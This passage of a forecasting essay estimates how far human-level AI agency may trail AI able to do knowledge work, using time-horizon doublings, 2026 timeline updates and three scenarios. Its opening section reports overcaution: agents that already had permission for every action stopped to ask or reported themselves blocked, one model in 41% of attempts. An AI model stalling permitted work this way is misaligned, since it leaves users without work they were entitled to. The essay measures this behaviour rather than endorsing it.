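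The opposite error is to conclude that an ability is missing when training has only discouraged its use. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites psychology's distinction between performance, what someone does on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the pending tasks, more than any other model, but stopped to ask or reported itself blocked in 41% of its attempts to do them, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents already had permission for every action. On three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask in every run, Opus 5.5 always earned full marks, so its questions there were unnecessary.

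Such caution seems to come mostly from the model rather than the scaffold. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that Claude Haiku asked for confirmation in 38% of runs with one scaffold and 45% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Evaluators can test whether a system is restrained or unable by repeating the placement with one extra sentence, which tells every candidate that they may start and finish work within their permissions without asking. A jump in the initiative score would show that the system already had the ability. If the score doesn't jump, the system may lack the ability, or its training may be too strong for one sentence to overcome.

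Because the milestone concerns ability, the better result should count, but all four scores must come from the same version of the instructions. Otherwise developers could test initiative with bold instructions and judgement with cautious ones, and pass with a combination that no employer could use.

The greatest practical obstacle is the cost of human participants. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for the original time-horizon study. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that compared researchers using different AI models, gave each participant eight hours of active working time. Testing twenty people in each of two jobs for 480 hours per person would take 19,200 hours and cost £768,000 in wages at £40 an hour. Many AI systems could be compared with the same human results, provided that new offices were as hard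 as the old ones.

Showing that a system falls short of human level is much cheaper than showing that it doesn't. If a system matched the median person on initiative, the chance that five randomly chosen people would all beat it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Evaluators could therefore name the system's likely weakest component in advance, hire five people, and pay for the full group only if the system beat at least one of them.

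## How long the gap between the milestones could be

Until evaluators run such a test, we can only forecast how far human-level agency will trail knowledge work. Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, offers a useful method, though he doesn't apply it to agency. He starts with AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecasts how much longer several later developments will take.

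| Development after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

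Forecasting each gap separately is useful because the gaps have different causes. Alexander's adoption gap depends mostly on businesses and regulators. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. The gap to genius depends more on whether AI speeds up AI research. His median is four years for genius and ten for adoption, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive before ordinary AI has finished spreading.

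Forecasters can't estimate the date of the first milestone and the length of the later gaps separately and then add them, because the same causes affect both. AI-run research that brought the first milestone in 2027 would probably shorten the later gaps too, while a shortage of computing power that delayed it until 2045 would probably lengthen them.

An agency gap of this kind would be the time from the knowledge-work milestone to human-level agency. Unlike Alexander's gaps, it could be negative, because human-level agency might come first.

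### How the 2026 forecasts changed

Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, and its forecasters have changed their minds considerably since he wrote. They had already shortened their timelines in an April update, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median moved partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he now estimated that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year at 80% success, rather than three. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling.

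By August the team trusted this method less. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. The team preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's medians were a twofold speed-up at the time, a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder, and five months for each doubling of the extra speed (the speed-up minus one). The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

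A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The forecasters found the agreement somewhat encouraging but admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

METR then estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that it would be reached before 2029.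 The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

The white-collar forecast implies at least a 35% chance that the agency gap is about a year or less. AI that could automate all white-collar work would have passed both milestones, because it would have to replace employees with broad briefs as well as those with narrow ones. No AI has passed either milestone yet, so if such an AI arrives by the end of 2027, the milestones can be at most about 13 months apart, whichever comes first.

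There are reasons to be cautious about this claim. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models' scores on such an index could start rising twice as fast without their initiative improving any faster.

The forecast wait also depends on how a milestone is defined, by a factor of two or three in Cotra's estimate. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (April 2026) expected AI research to reach adequacy, the point at which it would not stop completely without people, within a couple of years. She expected parity, where losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people, another couple of years after that. Two forecasters who agree about everything else will therefore report waits that differ by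 roughly a factor of two if one uses "automated research" to mean adequacy and the other uses it to mean parity.

### Counting the doublings

Time horizons allow a simple calculation of how long a longer requirement takes to meet:

$$\text{gap} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{required}}}{H_{\text{start}}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the doubling time of horizons, $H_{\text{required}}$ is the horizon the milestone requires, and $H_{\text{start}}$ is the horizon at the beginning of the gap. To calculate the wait from now, we can set $H_{\text{start}}$ to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. The table compares their doubling time of 3.6 months with the seven months that was typical until 2024.

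| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Three working months (500 hours) | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |

Models would reach tasks a work-year long in about September 2028 at the faster rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one. Requiring a year instead of a month multiplies the wait by 2.4, about as large an effect as Cotra describes. The working definition of human-level agency gives the duration only as "over months", so the second row may fit it better than the third.

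Errors in the starting figure matter less. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add more, between 7 and 12 months at the same rate, because recent models' 80% horizons have been between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

Extrapolating horizons has worked reasonably well over short periods. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought this was much too low because of Opus 4.6, although the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so some of the agreement may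 be luck.

The table shows how long people might wait from today. To calculate the gap between the milestones instead, we set $H_{\text{start}}$ to the horizon at which AI reaches the knowledge-work milestone. If most jobs require a horizon of a month and human-level agency requires a year, the second horizon is 12 times the first. The gap is then about three and a half doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. This calculation doesn't use the present horizon, so the result doesn't depend on whether 27 hours is right. If both milestones require the same horizon, there is no gap.

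### What the calculation leaves out

A longer horizon is mainly evidence of persistence, while initiative, goal stability and judgement may improve on quite different schedules. Suppose each of the four components has an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. The chance of reaching the milestone by then is also 80% if the components always arrive together, but only 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent, so a forecaster can be fairly confident about every component and still expect the milestone to come after 2030.

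*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to show how much one slowly improving ability could delay AI that outperforms the top experts. It divides research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, into two parts. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, which researchers can check fairly quickly. The other, called validity, is judging whether a better measurement means a better product, which is much harder to check. The model predicts that this AI will arrive in June 2027 if both parts improve at the same rate, and in February 2029 if validity improves at a sixth of that rate.

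The delay is only 20 months because the other abilities keep accelerating research, which also speeds up progress on validity. The rate of one sixth is an assumption, but validity has a lot in common with the judgement an employee needs about which work is worth doing.

A component that develops slowly doesn't necessarily widen the gap, because it may also delay the knowledge-work milestone. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, wrote in the August AI Futures Project update that "epistemics and alignment" could plausibly be the bottleneck for the automated coder. If models can't reliably reason honestly or do what their developers intend, they will do poorly at both coding and management.

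The starting point depends on how messy the work is. Redwood Research estimates that models' horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies as on METR's. The same models would then have horizons 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of work as on the second, a difference equal to 19 to 21 months of progress at the faster rate.

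80,000 Hours describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of month-long projects in non-software fields such as product management. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, met all the requirements in only about 3% of tasks.

If AI starts from a lower horizon on messy work but improves at the same rate as on clean work, both milestones come later and the gap between them changes little, because ordinary jobs are messy too. The gap grows if agency depends on messier work than most jobs do, or if AI improves more slowly on messy work. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours analysis, says no existing evaluation can show whether AI is improving faster on clean or messy work. Forecasters therefore have to guess the value of $D$ that matters most.

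AI-driven research could shorten every doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what METR's finding implies about researchers at Anthropic. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the improvement in methods speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much work.

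Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that researchers now need a speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report twelvefold. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, models reach a work-year in 17 months, compared with 22 months with a constant doubling time. They would reach any longer horizon within 36 months. The choice between one year and three would then matter much less, which helps explain why Lifland and colleagues say that disagreement about the shape of this curve can lead to vastly different predictions.

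It is unclear how long such acceleration could last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration toward RSI (recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Wiblin expects AI companies to use such a large share of the world's chips by 2030 that they can no longer expand their computing power as quickly. Some lessons about agency may also take time to learn however fast researchers work. For example, if a model has to run a real payroll for three months before anyone knows whether its decisions were good, speeding up research tenfold would not shorten those three months.

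### Three cases

Agency comes later if managers can divide most jobs into tasks that AI completes and people check, while initiative and judgement improve slowly because they are hard to score in training. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects something like this. He thinks AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the essential but hard-to-formalise "interstitial" work between tasks. He cites programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. In Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated the company's research, the highest level is still at 0%. If Narayanan is right, the gap could last for many years.

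The milestones would arrive at about the same time if most jobs need so much initiative and judgement that AI can't match human workers without something close to human-level agency. The same would happen if automated research supplied any missing ability within months. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues fit this case best.

Agency comes earlier if developers can train systems to run open-ended projects while poor craft or poor perception still keeps those systems out of many jobs. Such a system might manage an architecture practice well, choosing sensibly what to pursue and when to consult a client, but be unable to produce an acceptable drawing. Results from the Remote Labor Index make this more plausible, since agents there failed more often because their work was amateurish than because they left projects incomplete.

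Two kinds of evidence could help distinguish the cases by the end of 2027: how well AI does assigned work, such as Epoch AI's office tasks and the Remote Labor Index, and how well it runs a real business. By July 2026, the AI-run café in Stockholm that 80,000 Hours describes had gone from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and the shop in San Francisco from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. The shop's AI handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Wiblin says that if these businesses turned a profit and competed successfully with human managers, it would be a very big sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

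| Case | Gap | Observation by the end of 2027 that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency later | More than six months after knowledge work | AI meets an employee's standard on most assigned office tasks, but still runs a shop worse than a typical human manager |
| Together | Within six months either way | AI reaches both standards within the same six months |
| Agency earlier | More than six months before knowledge work | AI runs a shop as well as a typical human manager for months, but still fails most freelance projects |

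Profit alone would be a poor test, because most of the San Francisco shop's losses came from commercial rent. A fairer test would compare the shop with one run by a human manager in similar premises with the same starting money.

Reasonable weights at present might be 50% for agency coming later, 35% for the milestones coming together and 15% for agency coming earlier. These are judgements, not calculated results. Agency coming later gets the most weight because training still favours work that is easy to score, and agency coming earlier gets the least because developers would have to overcome that bias before AI had mastered most ordinary jobs.

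If agency comes later, a median gap of about two years seems plausible. That is close to the 20-month delay in ronbodkin's model and within the 13 to 25 months that separate a one-month horizon from a one-year horizon. In Alexander's format, the gap would then have a 50% chance of being less than six months, counting cases where agency comes first, and a 75% chance of being less than two years. The remaining 25% covers longer gaps, including the lasting one that Narayanan expects.

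The observations in the table would change these weights but wouldn't settle the question. For example, suppose that in 2027 AI met the standard on office tasks but still ran shops badly, and that this result was three times as likely if agency comes later than if it doesn't. The weight on agency coming later would then rise from 50% to 75%.
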